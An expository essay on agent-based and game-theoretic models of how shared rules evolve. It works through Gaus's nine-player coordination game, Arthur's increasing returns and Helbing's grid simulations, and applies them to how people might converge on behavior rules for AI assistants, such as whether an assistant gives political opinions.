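# Agent-based simulations of rule evolution and what they can show about AI norms

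## The question and the parts of a simulation

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many individual agents follow simple rules while a researcher observes what happens to the group. The method is new in political philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Public Justification*, Ryan Muldoon introduced it in a 2019 book to social contract theory, which asks on what terms people could agree to live together. Gerald Gaus, a liberal political philosopher, drew on Muldoon's work in his last book, *The Open Society and Its Complexities* (2021), to find out when people with very different moral outlooks would settle on common rules.

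The same problem arises for AI behavior rules, which are general instructions on how an AI system should act in a kind of situation. For example, under rule R1, an assistant declines to give its own view on contested political questions. Under R2, it gives a view when a user asks for one and labels it as its own. Suppose everyone would prefer either rule to none, since without a rule an assistant might refuse one user, lecture the next and slip an opinion into a summary for a third. Suppose also that people disagree about which rule is better, even after hearing each other out. They then have reason to adopt a rule, but their reasons don't determine which one. Gaus held that social evolution, in which people gradually adjust to what others do, can settle such a choice, and simulations are a way to check how that might happen.

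### Why several rules survive

Public justification is a standard for rules that people impose on one another. In the encyclopedia entry, a coercive law is publicly justified if and only if each member of the public has sufficient reason to endorse it. Gaus extended the standard to the moral rules people use to make demands on each other, whether or not a state enforces them. That wider version could cover an assistant's conduct.

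Philosophers disagree about which reasons count. Consensus theorists, following John Rawls, want reasons that all citizens share or can at least access. Convergence theorists such as Gaus and Kevin Vallier let people accept the same rule for different reasons. One person may favor R1 because she thinks no company should nudge millions of voters at once. A religious user may favor it because he believes moral counsel should come from people, and a third may tolerate it because it is predictable. Vallier requires only that others can see each reason as a reason for the person who holds it, by that person's own standards. Gaus adds a moderate idealization, which corrects people's obvious errors but otherwise leaves their convictions unchanged.

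A person has sufficient reason to accept a rule when they have grounds for accepting it and no defeater, which is a consideration that cancels those grounds. Convergence theorists allow private reasons for accepting a rule, so they must also allow private reasons for rejecting it. One person's defeater is enough to disqualify a rule for everyone. The philosopher David Enoch concluded that no rule would qualify in a varied public, because someone will have a defeater for any given proposal.

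Schultz-Bergin (2021), in *Does Convergence Liberalism Risk Anarchy?*, replies to Enoch with an example of three friends choosing where to eat. Aly is a vegan, Barry wants steak and Chris mostly wants company. If each names only a favorite restaurant, no place suits them all. But the proper test compares options in pairs, and one option is not eating together. Barry may dislike the vegan restaurant and still prefer it to losing the evening. Aly may prefer going home to eating at a restaurant for exotic meats. She then has a defeater for that restaurant, but if she insists on that defeater, she loses her friends' company. People who bluster in political arguments rarely mean to accept that kind of loss, so real defeaters should be less common than loud objections.

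The eligible set contains the rules that no member ranks below having no common rule. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of Gaus's *The Order of Public Reason* explains that members rank the rules in the set differently but all prefer any of them to no rule. A rule under which an assistant presents its maker's politics as neutral fact would probably be excluded, because many people would prefer no rule. Most convergence theorists then apply a Pareto rule, which removes any option that everyone ranks below some other eligible option. For example, a rule that an assistant must refuse even to describe the positions in a political dispute might be eligible because everybody prefers it to no rule, but it would still be removed if everybody preferred R1 to it.

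The trimming seldom leaves only one rule, because two people with different favorites are enough to keep two rules in the set. If R1 is Ana's favorite among the eligible rules, everyone can't rank another eligible rule above R1, because Ana doesn't. The same is true of R2 if it is Ben's favorite.

The set may be empty. Schultz-Bergin grants that on some matters people may care more about getting their way than about acting together. Gaus replies that people generally find a second-best rule better than none, but this is an empirical claim that could be false of a given public on a given issue. Someone who believes that any political opinion from a machine does more harm than erratic behavior has a defeater for R2. In the example, both R1 and R2 are assumed to be eligible, but a survey might show otherwise.

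When the set does hold several rules, a vote does not automatically settle which one to adopt. Schultz-Bergin notes that a decision procedure confers public justification on its result only if the procedure is itself publicly justified, and he mentions social evolution as the alternative. Vallier (2022), in *The Social Philosophy of Gerald Gaus*, recounts that Gaus first modeled public justification as a bargain and later admitted that the model gave less guidance than he had hoped. By 2011 Gaus relied on social evolution instead. *Context Dependence in Gaus's Evolutionary Account of Public Reason* (Costa 2017) summarizes this as a process whose outcome no member foresees or constructs and every member has sufficient reason to accept.

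### The game that remains

Ana and Ben now face an impure coordination game (an older name is the Battle of the Sexes). Both prefer acting on the same rule to acting on different ones, but they disagree about which rule is best. They act on a rule by holding assistants to it, which means relying on it, complaining when an assistant breaks it and telling newcomers to expect it. The first number in each cell of the table is Ana's payoff and the second is Ben's. The numbers are arbitrary apart from their order.

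| | Ben acts on R1 | Ben acts on R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana acts on R1 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ana acts on R2 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

If both act on R1, neither gains by switching alone, because Ana's payoff would fall from 2 to 0 and Ben's from 1 to 0. The same holds if both act on R2. Both outcomes are equilibria, and the payoffs don't favor either one, since swapping the two names and the two rules leaves the table unchanged. The game differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Ben may wish that Ana had joined him on R2, but once she acts on R1, he has no reason to act on R2.

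The zeros are the payoffs when the players share no rule. Schultz-Bergin allows a small payoff for going separate ways. If that payoff were 0.5 for each player, the game would keep its structure. If it were 1.5, Ana would rather stay on R1 alone than join Ben on R2, meaning she would have a defeater for R2.

The table may not fit AI assistants at all. In the dinner story, Chris eventually suggests an Indian restaurant with a menu split nearly evenly between vegan and meat dishes, which leaves most of the disputed choice to each diner. A developer could similarly let each user choose R1 or R2, and people who care only about their own conversations would then have little need to coordinate. But this setting wouldn't help someone who worries about R2's effect on other people's votes, and it would do little for a school that has to pick one configuration for all its pupils. Simulations of coordination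 are relevant to AI rules only to the extent that people gain from having the same rule.

With more than two people, Ana's better choice depends on how many of the others act on each rule. Suppose she meets the others at random, and a share *x* of them act on R2. She earns 2(1 − *x*) on average by acting on R1 and *x* by acting on R2, so she does better with R2 once *x* exceeds two thirds. This is her switching threshold, the share of others who must follow the rival rule before she does better by joining them. For someone who prefers R1 only slightly, with payoffs of 1.1 for R1 and 1 for R2, the threshold is about 52 percent.

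### What a simulation has to specify

In an agent-based model, agents make their own decisions by formal rules and interact locally, and the modeler studies the patterns that emerge in the community (*Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2023). According to *Chapter 0. Introduction*, an introductory text on the method, its defining feature is that each unit of the real system has its own agent to represent it, and interactions between agents represent interactions between those units.

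A modeler who wants to simulate the choice between R1 and R2 first decides how many agents there are, which rule each prefers and by how much, and which rule each follows at the start. The agents may act on payoffs like those in the table, or on expectations about what others will do, which each agent revises as it watches them. The modeler also decides who meets whom. Every agent may see every other, agents may meet in random pairs, or each may deal only with a few fixed neighbors.

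The update rule determines whether an agent changes its behavior after a round. The agent might choose whatever would have earned the most against the others' last choices. Or it might copy the neighbor who earned the most, which doesn't require working out what it would have earned by behaving differently.

Timing can decide the outcome. Suppose Ana starts on R1 and Ben on R2, and each chooses the best reply to what the other did last. If both revise at the same time, Ana moves to R2 while Ben moves to R1, so they still don't match and will keep swapping forever. If they revise one at a time, whoever moves first joins the other, and they settle on R2 if Ana moves first or R1 if Ben does.

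If a coin decides who moves first, half of the runs will end on R1 and half on R2, so a single run shows very little. Modelers therefore repeat the simulation many times with fresh random draws and report how often each outcome occurs. An average of 50 percent of agents on R1 across those runs could mean that the population splits evenly every time, or that all agents agree every time, on R1 in half the runs and on R2 in the rest. A run can stop after a fixed number of rounds or when no agent would switch rules. With a fixed number, a population that is still changing can look like one that has failed to agree.

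The main alternative to simulation is to solve equations. *Agent-Based Modeling vs. Equation-Based Modeling* (Parunak, Savit and Riolo, 1998) describes this approach as identifying a system's variables and evaluating or integrating equations that relate them. For R1 and R2, the obvious variable is *x*, the share of the population that follows R2. In an equation of this kind, no R1 supporter with Ana's payoffs has a reason to switch at *x* = 0.3. But in a simulation with fixed neighbors, one such supporter may have six neighbors, five of whom already follow R2. Five sixths is above her threshold, so she switches, and her switch may put a neighbor above his threshold too. The advantage of equations is that a solution with letters in place of numbers covers every value of the payoffs, while a simulation covers only the values that somebody ran.

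### Whose norms evolve

"The evolution of AI norms" can mean a process in any of three populations, and they have little in common.

Public justification is about the population of people who use AI systems or are affected by other people's use. They hold the reasons and the defeaters. They come to expect R1 or R2 based on what they have seen assistants do and what they hear assistants ought to do. They can press for a rule as customers, critics and voters, but they do not write it.

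Developers write the rules for their models, and some, including OpenAI and Anthropic, publish them. There are few developers, and they differ greatly in size. When a large developer switches from R1 to R2, one release can change the behavior that millions of users see. A developer's payoffs include sales, reputation and the risk of regulation, and a company that wants its product to stand out may see no benefit in following the same rule as its rivals.

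AI agents can also interact with each other. For example, one may ask another for its opinion of a bill and get either a refusal or a labeled view. They can go through many rounds in the time a person needs for one. Many may be copies of a single model, so a hundred agents may not make a hundred independent choices. If they do settle on a rule, their agreement does not show that the people it affects have sufficient reason to accept it.

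Anyone who applies a simulation to AI norms has to say which of these populations its agents resemble, and what a meeting, a payoff and an update represent in that population. A model in which neighbors copy one another might fit users well but be useless for a handful of companies with legal departments.

### Three claims about rule evolution

One claim in this literature is that diversity can help agreement, nearly the opposite of what Enoch expected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Gaus came to doubt whether his 2011 account would lead to common rules in many cases, and that in 2021 he argued that diverse agents who choose freely in response to one another can converge more often. "Diversity" here could mean that people prefer different rules, as Ana and Ben do, or that they differ in how much they care about acting on the same rule as everyone else.

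Another claim is that convergence can be fast. Modelers measure speed in rounds, and the length of a round depends on what it represents. Ten rounds could be ten product releases by developers, which might take years, or a few seconds of messages among AI agents.

The outcome is also supposed to be stable, which in the table means that nobody gains by changing alone. Rawls wanted something stronger, which he called stability for the right reasons. It requires that each person have moral reason to support the common arrangement, so that the arrangement doesn't rest on a balance of power. Users who put up with R1 only because every assistant on the market follows it would meet the weaker condition, and the payoffs would not distinguish them from users who had thought about R1 and accepted it.

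## Gaus's nine-player game

Ana and Ben can settle on a rule in one step, whoever moves first. A larger group includes people who hardly care which rule the group adopts and people who care a great deal, and one person's change of mind can prompt another's. Gaus (2011) described a group of nine in *The Demands of Impartiality and the Evolution of Morality* and called its problem the Kantian Coordination Game, which is small enough to calculate by hand.

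The name refers to Immanuel Kant, whose idea of a morality that all free and equal people can endorse underlies public justification. Gaus argues that when people hold different values, impartial reflection can only narrow down the candidates for such a morality, though some of Kant's followers hope it will identify a single one.

### Values and the update rule

The players, A to I, choose between two rules, M1 and M2. In the running example, M1 could be R1, under which an assistant keeps its political views to itself, and M2 could be R2. Each player values each rule by his or her own standards.

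| Player | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of M1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Value of M2 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

A player's payoff is the value she places on the rule she acts on, multiplied by the number of other players who act on it. If nobody else follows her rule, her payoff is zero, even if she values the rule highly. All the values are positive, so everyone prefers sharing either rule to sharing none, and both rules are eligible.

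In the first round, players who prefer one rule follow it. A, B, C and D choose M2, while F, G, H and I choose M1. E values the rules equally and tosses a coin, which comes up M2. After each round, every player counts how many of the other eight chose each rule, works out how well they would do under each rule if the others repeated their choices, and picks the better one, keeping their current rule if the two tie.

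### Four rounds to agreement

After the first round, five players are on M2 and four on M1. F sees five others on M2, which she values at 5, and three others on M1, which she values at 7. Her payoff would be 25 from M2 and 21 from M1, so she switches to M2. The other M1 supporters don't switch, because M1 still gives them a higher payoff.

After F switches, six of the other players are on M2 and two are on M1, so G would get 24 from M2 and only 16 from M1. G switches in the third round. That leaves only H and I on M1, with seven players on M2, and both switch in the fourth round. The table gives the payoffs that F, G, H and I each compare, with M2 first.

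| Player | Five others on M2 | Six others on M2 | Seven others on M2 | Switching threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | **25** vs. 21 | | | 58% |
| G | 20 vs. 24 | **24** vs. 16 | | 67% |
| H | 15 vs. 27 | 18 vs. 18 | **21** vs. 9 | 75% |
| I | 10 vs. 30 | 12 vs. 20 | **14** vs. 10 | 83% |

This is a cascade, in which each agent's switch gives the next agent reason to switch. Agent I would never have followed F directly. She switches only because G has, and G switches only because F has.

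The last column comes from a short derivation. Let *v* be the value a player gives her own rule and *w* the value she gives the rival. Of the *n* other players, *m* follow the rival. The rival rule pays her *wm* and her own pays *v*(*n* − *m*). She switches when *wm* > *v*(*n* − *m*), which rearranges to

*m*/*n* > *v*/(*v* + *w*).

F's threshold is 7/12, or about 58 percent. G's is 8/12, H's is 9/12 and I's is 10/12. The formula also gives Ana's threshold of two thirds from her payoffs of 2 and 1.

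The rounds match the thresholds. Five of the eight other players is 62.5 percent, enough for F but not for G. Six of eight is 75 percent, which is enough for G and exactly H's threshold, so H is tied at 18. Seven of eight is 87.5 percent, enough for I.

### E's coin

Suppose the coin had come up M1 instead. Five players start on M1 and four on M2. D, who values M1 at 5 and M2 at 7, compares 25 with 21 and switches to M1. C follows because 24 is more than 16, then B and A switch together, and everyone ends on M1. The players and their values are the same as before, but a different coin toss by the one indifferent player has reversed the result for the eight who have a preference.

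E is also tied after the first round, since the other eight are split four and four. If she tossed again at every tie, she might move to M1 just as F moved to M2. Both would then want to move back, and the group would return to its starting point. This would only delay the cascade if all the players revised at the same time. But if they revised one at a time, E went first, and her second toss came up M1, D would have reason to follow her and the cascade would run toward M1.

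The cascade leaves some players worse off than at the start. With all nine on M2, A earns 80 a round, up from 40, and F earns 40, up from 21. But H falls from 27 to 24 and I from 30 to 16. H and I each switched because M2 was her best choice given what the others had just done. By then, too few players were left on M1 for her to earn what she had at the start.

### When the group stays divided

Gaus notes that, as an exception, a population split equally between people like A and people like I won't converge. With four of each, an I-type on M1 has three others following the same rule and gets 30. If she switched to M2, which she values at 2, she would join four others and get only 8. A-types face the same comparison in reverse, so nobody moves. The result is a split equilibrium, a stable state in which different parts of a population keep following different rules.

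The threshold formula shows that the exception applies well beyond an even division. An I-type switches to M2 only when more than five sixths of the other players are on it. With six A-types and three I-types, each I-type compares 12 for switching with 20 for staying, and stays. She switches only when the split reaches seven to two, where she compares 14 with 10. A minority with strong views can therefore keep its own rule against a majority twice its size, and in a large population it can do so until it shrinks to about a sixth.

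The split also raises a difficulty about eligibility. An A-type earns 30 in the divided group of eight but would earn only 14 if everyone followed M1. He still prefers M1 to having no shared rule, which would earn him zero, so M1 passes the eligibility test. But he already shares a rule with the people who agree with him, and he has no reason to trade that for M1. Whether a rule is acceptable to everyone may therefore depend on whether we compare it with having no shared rule or with two working communities.

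### Increasing returns

A choice has increasing returns when its payoff rises as more people make it. Gaus takes the idea from the economist W. Brian Arthur. In the nine-player game, F's switch raises G's payoff from M2 by 4 and lowers her payoff from M1 by 8. This 12-point swing takes M2 from 4 points worse for her than M1 to 8 points better.

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers have no preference for either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone else chooses it too. His formal model has two technologies, A and B, and two equally common types of buyer, one that naturally prefers A and one that naturally prefers B. Buyers reach the market in random order, and each permanently adopts whichever technology has the higher payoff at that moment. A technology's payoff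 is a fixed amount for that type of buyer plus an increment for every earlier adopter.

Suppose each buyer values her favorite technology at 10 and the other at 2, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value. She abandons her favorite once the other leads by more than 8 adopters. Until then, each new buyer is equally likely to choose either technology, and it takes 81 buyers on average for one to go from a tie to a lead of 9. After that, buyers of both types choose the leader, so its lead can only grow. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a restatement of the 1989 version, notes that one of the two technologies must eventually lock in.

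Arthur's buyers are as polarized as the A-types and I-types who stay divided in Gaus's game, yet Arthur's market always tips. The main reason is timing. Gaus's players all start at once on their favorites, so each camp has all its members from the beginning. If they instead arrived one at a time and chose permanently, the first arrival would determine what everyone else chose. Suppose she is an A-type and chooses M2. An I-type who comes next can earn 2 by joining her or nothing by following M1 alone, so he joins her, and so does everyone after him.

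Arthur found that choices of this kind are hard to predict, because small events don't average out, and hard to reverse. In Gaus's game, E's coin flip is such a small event. The final state is also hard to reverse. Once everyone is on M2, player A would lose 80 points by being the only one to leave, and even player I, who likes M2 least, would lose 16, so a modest incentive to return to M1 would move nobody.

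Arthur also found that a market can lock in the worse technology. Gaus can accept this more easily than an economist can, because he holds in his 2013 *Précis* of *The Order of Public Reason* that, from the impartial point of view, no rule in the optimal eligible set is better than any other. If that is right, it is not a moral mistake to let accident pick among them. But increasing returns can also sustain bad rules, and Gaus acknowledges that societies get stuck at oppressive conventions. He thinks state power can sometimes move them off, though it can also move them to a convention that nobody has justified.

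### How an accident can justify a rule

Before the game starts, nobody can tell player I that M2 is the right rule, because M1 has just as good a claim. Once everyone follows M2, she would earn 16 by following it and nothing by following M1 alone. She then has reason, by her own standards, to act on M2, even though she hasn't changed her mind about which rule is better. The same is true of the other eight players. Gaus thinks social evolution has then completed a justification that reasoning could only begin, and M2 has become the one publicly justified rule. He even says that only an evolved morality can be justified to everyone.

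Schultz-Bergin noted that a fairer method than a coin toss by someone who doesn't care would itself need public justification. Gaus's process avoids this problem because the players converge without having justified any selection procedure. Gaus also thinks that people have formed real expectations around an actual equilibrium, unlike a merely possible one, and that these expectations give one person standing to hold another to the rule.

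In *Moral Equilibria* (Cato Unbound, 2011), a reply to critics, Gaus describes a justified morality among free and equal people as a sort of Nash equilibrium, a state in which nobody can do better by changing alone. A Nash equilibrium isn't enough for justification, because the divided group of A-types and I-types is also in one and has no common rule. Everyone must also have arrived at the same rule, and that rule must have been eligible to begin with.

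The second condition appears in the arithmetic if player I values M2 at −2 instead of 2. Her threshold becomes 10/8, or 125 percent, which no majority can exceed. The other eight still converge on M2, but she does not. She has a defeater for M2 or, in Gaus's terms, M2 falls below her baseline. Even if the other eight are unanimous, they have no moral authority to hold her to M2.

Players H and I still ended up worse off than they began. Gaus's conclusion holds if we ask only whether each player has reason to follow M2 now that the others do, but it looks weaker if endorsing a rule means being glad that the group reached it. Player I can truthfully say that she has reason to comply and that she wishes F had never moved. In the running example, she might be a user who accepts opinionated assistants because everyone around her now expects them.

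### Objections to the game

Gaus concedes that his update rule is crude. Players look only at the last round and never make mistakes, though rare mistakes can decide which convention lasts in the long run. They also face no penalty for switching. F, who starts the cascade, gains just 4 points by switching, so a 5-point penalty from retraining habits or losing face would keep her on M1. None of the others would then have reason to switch, and the group would stay divided five to four.

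He also concedes that everyone in the game meets everyone else. Suppose instead that the nine stood in a line in alphabetical order, and each dealt only with the people next to them. F would have E on one side following M2 and G on the other following M1. She would get 5 from following M2 and 7 from following M1, so she would stay with M1. G, H and I would have only M1 followers next to them. The line would remain divided between E and F, even though its members have the same values that produced unanimity before.

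The third concession is that Gaus chose the distribution of values. The cascade continues only if each switch raises the share of players on M2 above another player's threshold. If each of F's values changed by one point, to 8 and 4 like G's, her threshold would rise to 67 percent. With only 62.5 percent on M2, she would not switch, and the cascade would stop. Gaus later built a larger model to study how the mix of attitudes affects cascades.

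An even spread of opinion, on the other hand, strongly favors agreement. In a large population, values for M1 might run evenly from 2 to 10, with each person's two values adding up to 12 as in the game. If a share *x* follows M2 in one round, everyone with a threshold below *x* follows it in the next, and that share is 1.5*x* − 0.25 until it reaches 100 percent. An exact 50–50 division would persist, but any lead grows by half each round, so a majority of 51 percent becomes unanimous in ten rounds. The quick result with nine players therefore depends on having plenty of people in the middle, not on the small number of players.

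The game is also limited because players in a coordination game have no temptation to cheat, whereas a person can gain by breaking many of the moral rules that others keep. Gaus's broader theory relies on people who internalize rules and punish violators. Costa points out that without such people, a group could not converge on a rule that frustrates some members' goals. He doubts that Gaus has shown they are common enough, since much of the evidence comes from experiments whose conditions, such as anonymity, hardly resemble life in a modern society.

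Gaus does not concede the objection that his players lack foresight. Each player assumes that the others will repeat their last move, even during a cascade. Suppose F understands the game and knows that E tosses a new coin whenever E is tied. By staying on M1, F gives up 4 points in the next round and more later. But E remains tied as long as F stays, and E's next toss may come up M1. D would then have reason to switch, and the cascade would reverse. F would end up with 56 points a round under M1 instead of 40 under M2. If F expects to live with the result for a long time, holding out is a reasonable gamble.

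But D can reason in the same way. If E's coin comes up M1, D may hold out, hoping that the next toss brings E back. Each side then waits for the other to give in, and the group may stay divided for as long as both can bear it. Players H and I earn more in the divided group than under M2, so they would be happy with that and would even have reason to pay F to stay.

Crooked Timber's *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle of the sexes* (2024) recounts the political scientist Jack Knight's argument that stories of spontaneous order are special cases of a wider family of coordination games in which interests partly conflict. When players can wait, the outcome may favor whoever loses least from a period of disagreement, and that advantage may have nothing to do with anyone's moral reasons. A rule reached this way could still be eligible, but it would be harder to describe as the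 work of good-willed people adjusting to each other.

Arthur deliberately left such maneuvers out. His buyers can't wait, because their old equipment has worn out, and their payoffs depend only on earlier adopters, so they needn't guess what later ones will do. Foresight can also favor joining early. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, found that rational expectations about later choices can make lock-in worse. If G, H and I all expect M2 to win, they may as well join at once, which ends the cascade in a single round. Whether foresight speeds up agreement or prevents it depends on what the players expect of each other, and the nine-player game doesn't model how those expectations form.

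## Gaus's model of disagreement about agreement

The players in the nine-player game disagree about which rule is better but all agree that an unshared rule is worthless. Real people also disagree about whether an unshared rule has any value. One supporter of R1, under which an assistant keeps its political views to itself, may see no point in the rule unless most assistants follow it. Another may think it wrong to take political opinions from a machine, and would insist on R1 for her own assistant even if nobody else did.

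Gaus came to think that his theory made too little room for people like her. The PPE Society's *Jerry Gaus*, a memorial essay, recounts that he worried about this late in his career. People differ over how much they value living under common rules, and even over whom they want to share those rules with. Gaus (2018), in *Self-organizing moral systems*, began to model what happens when they do. He returned to the problem in *The Open Society and Its Complexities*, which he finished just before his death in 2020, according to the Niskanen Center's *Can open societies survive?*

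Gaus was criticizing social contract theory, in which the theorist begins by deciding who the parties are, what they disagree about, how strongly they want to agree and what happens if they fail. Rawls, for example, admits only people who are ready to propose fair terms and to keep them if others do. In *The Complexity of a Diverse Moral Order*, Gaus (2018) objects that the reasoning that leads people to disagree about justice also leads them to disagree about how far justice requires them to compromise. A theorist who gives everyone the same desire for agreement assumes away part of this disagreement. Gaus wanted each agent to decide for herself how far to compromise, and simulations to show which mixtures of people end up with a common rule.

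### Going your own way

Someone may reason that since everyone ought to do a certain thing, she ought to do it, even if nobody else does. Many people see this as the core of conscience. Gaus cites Cristina Bicchieri, a philosopher of social norms, who compares morality in this sense to brushing one's teeth, because it serves its purpose even if nobody else does it. If two people reason this way and disagree, they play what Gaus calls the Go Your Own Way game. If they instead see justice as a relation between people, which nobody can do much to secure alone, they play the Reconciliation game.

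The table shows how Ana, who favors R1, and Ben, who favors R2, rank the four outcomes in each game. Ana's ranking comes first.

| What they do | Go Your Own Way | Reconciliation |
|---|---|---|
| Both act on R1 | 1st, 4th | 1st, 2nd |
| Both act on R2 | 4th, 1st | 2nd, 1st |
| Ana acts on R1, Ben on R2 | 2nd, 2nd | 3rd, 3rd |
| Ana acts on R2, Ben on R1 | 3rd, 3rd | 4th, 4th |

In Go Your Own Way, Ana does better by acting on R1 whatever Ben does, and Ben does better by acting on R2 whatever Ana does. In the only equilibrium, they follow different rules and each sees the other as doing wrong. Gaus expects them to punish each other, if only with gossip and ridicule. He cites evidence that people tend to retaliate when punished for an act they don't consider wrong, so punishment can lead to more punishment. In the Reconciliation game, Ana would rather share R2 with Ben than act on R1 alone.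 Both shared rules are then equilibria, and the game is the impure coordination game from the dinner example, with a small payoff for following different rules.

Gaus says that the game a person plays depends on how much she cares about just relations with others, compared with acting on her own conclusion, and on how far she thinks the rival rule falls short of her own. She is more likely to reconcile the more she cares about those relations and the smaller she thinks the gap is.

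A simple formula combines the two judgments. Let *v* be the value she places on her own rule when everyone follows it, *w* the value she places on the rival, and *c* the fraction of a rule's value that she secures by acting on it alone. In the nine-player game *c* is zero. Acting alone on her own rule is worth *cv* to her and sharing the rival is worth *w*, so she will reconcile only if *w* > *cv*, which means that *c* must be below *w*/*v*. Player F, who values the rules at 7 and 5, can secure up to 71 percent of a rule's value alone and still prefer to share M2. For player I, with values of 10 and 2, the limit is 20 percent. (The formula reverses Gaus's order for Ana's two worst outcomes in Go Your Own Way, but this doesn't affect what she does.)

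### What Gaus found

Gaus explored several basic agent-based models in *Self-organizing moral systems*. Each agent acts on her own view of justice, including her view of how much reconciliation matters, and responds to what the others decide. Surprisingly, he found that making a population more diverse can sometimes make agreement more likely.

In *The Complexity of a Diverse Moral Order*, Gaus adds that agents with diverse and sometimes even polarized views can come together under common rules in a surprising range of conditions. They do so through the same kind of cascade as in the nine-player game, which may eventually draw in people who strongly prefer another rule and don't greatly value reconciliation. He reports that high diversity tends to keep cascades from stopping partway.

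Gaus claims only "some initial grounds" for this conclusion. A catalogue of agent-based models lists a narrative description of his models but no code, so anyone repeating his runs has to rebuild the models from prose. The nine-player game is a simpler test of the basic claim.

### Diversity in the nine-player game

Players F, G, H and I all prefer M1. On average they value it at 8.5 and M2 at 3.5. Suppose we replace them with four identical players who hold those average values. Each has a switching threshold of 8.5/12, or 70.8 percent. If E's coin again comes up M2, each of the four sees five of the eight others on M2, which is 62.5 percent. Switching would earn her 17.5 and staying earns her 25.5, so nobody moves and the group stays split five to four.

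In the original group, F's threshold of 58 percent is low enough for her to start the cascade. The two groups have the same average opinion and the same number of players on each side, but only the original group has members who differ enough for one to follow another, so Gaus's claim holds here.

If E's coin comes up M1, however, the four identical players and E make five, which is enough to bring over D, then C, then B and A. The identical players therefore either win everyone over to M1 or keep the group divided, whereas the original four lose whenever the coin goes against them. Diversity helps the group agree because it lets the others win over M1's supporters one at a time. Someone who cares more about M1 than about agreement would do well to keep her allies united.

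Some kinds of variety don't help. If three of the four players valued the rules at 8 and 4 and the fourth valued them at 10 and 2, the averages would again be 8.5 and 3.5, but the lowest threshold would be 67 percent and nobody would move. Variety isn't always necessary either, since four copies of F would all switch in one round. A cascade needs somebody whose threshold lies just below the current share, then somebody whose threshold lies just below the new share, and so on. A group with varied opinions can include those people when the average player is too attached to her rule to move.

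### Diversity in how much agreement matters

The players can also differ in *c*, the fraction of a rule's value they secure alone. Suppose a rule that a share *x* of the others follow pays a player its value times *c* + (1 − *c*)*x*. Her switching threshold is then

(*v* − *cw*) / ((1 − *c*)(*v* + *w*)),

which reduces to the earlier formula when *c* is zero.

If *c* is 0.2 for all nine players, F's threshold rises from 58 to 62.5 percent. That is exactly the share she sees after E chooses M2, so her options are tied, she stays on M1, and the cascade never starts. Placing even a modest value on acting on one's own judgment is enough to keep the group divided.

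Now let *c* vary among the four M1 supporters while its average stays at 0.2. F gets 0, G and H get 0.1 each, and I gets 0.6. F switches first, G follows when she sees 75 percent on M2, and H follows at 87.5 percent. Only I remains on M1, because she would rather act on M1 alone than on M2 with everyone else. The group has moved from a five-to-four split to an eight-to-one split without any change in average opinion or in the average desire for agreement.

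The gain depends on which people care most about agreement. If F and I exchange their values of *c*, F's threshold rises to 83 percent, nobody else's is low enough to start the cascade, and the split stays at five to four. Diversity about the importance of agreement therefore helps in this game when people with moderate views of the rules are also the keenest to agree, but it may do nothing when they are the least keen. A survey could measure both attitudes, but it would have to report the correlation between them, because separate averages would not show whether the moderates are the keenest to agree.

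People may also disagree about whom they want to agree with. If F cared only about sharing a rule with E, G, H and I, one of them would be following M2 and three M1. She would then compare 5 with 21 and keep her current rule.

### Polarization

Gaus grants that deep moral polarization blocks reconciliation. In terms of the nine-player game, a polarized population lacks people in the middle who could start or sustain a cascade, which is why the evenly matched A-types and I-types stayed divided.

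Gaus thinks national politics makes the problem worse because a state often needs a single answer whether or not people agree. The majority is then tempted to impose its choice on everyone, and each faction waits for the next election to do the same to the other. He prefers what he calls a polycentric order, in which everyone shares some fundamental rules and smaller networks keep other rules among themselves. He writes that his own neighborhood has about as many hybrid cars as pickup trucks and still has an active neighborhood organization. In a polycentric order, a group of schools could keep R1 for their assistants while a debating club used R2, without either having to convert the other.

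### Two groups with incompatible preferences

*Conditions for the Emergence of Shared Norms in Populations with Incompatible Preferences* (Helbing, Yu and colleagues, 2014) simulates agents on a grid, with one agent on each square. The grid's opposite edges join, so every agent has the same number of neighbors. Some agents prefer behavior 1, the rest prefer behavior 2, and these preferences never change. When two agents meet, each earns *B* if it is doing what it prefers and a further *A* if both are doing the same thing.

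In each step, the program picks an agent at random and pairs it with another within a set distance. Each member of the pair then looks at a third agent nearby that shares its preference. If that agent earned more in its last meeting, the observer copies its behavior with a probability proportional to the difference in earnings. Agents also switch behavior at random 1 percent of the time.

These payoffs can produce either of Gaus's games, depending on *A* and *B*. If *A* is larger, an agent that meets someone from the other camp would rather match on the behavior it doesn't prefer than act alone on the one it does, as in the Reconciliation game. If *B* is larger, the agent does better by following its own preference, as in Go Your Own Way. When Helbing and colleagues set *A* to 1 and *B* to 1.2, most agents did what they preferred and no common behavior emerged.

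Most of their runs used *A* = 1 and *B* = 0.5, so that matching was worth twice as much as following one's preference. Suppose a share *s* of the others behave as an agent prefers. The agent earns *B* + *sA* on average if it does the same, and (1 − *s*)*A* if it switches. It should switch when

*B*/*A* < 1 − 2*s*.

When *B*/*A* is 0.5, *s* must be below a quarter, so the switching threshold is 75 percent, the same as player H's. The simulation results are consistent with this threshold. When 80 percent of agents preferred behavior 1 and half of each camp started on its preferred behavior, most of the other 20 percent adapted to behavior 1, but when only 60 percent preferred it, the two behaviors coexisted. Two equal camps whose members all started on their preferred behavior also stayed divided, which Helbing and colleagues call somewhat surprising given how much the agents gain from matching.

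The 60–40 split lasts partly because everyone has the same threshold. Suppose instead that *B* varied evenly from 0 to 1 within each camp, keeping its average at 0.5, and that each agent saw the whole population and chose whichever behavior had the higher payoff. Thresholds in the minority would then run from 50 to 100 percent. With 60 percent on behavior 1, a fifth of the minority would switch, raising the share to 68 percent. The number still on behavior 2 would keep shrinking by a fifth each round until hardly anyone was left, so diversity would again turn a lasting division into agreement. With a narrower spread, from 0.4 to 0.6, the lowest threshold would be 70 percent and nobody would switch.

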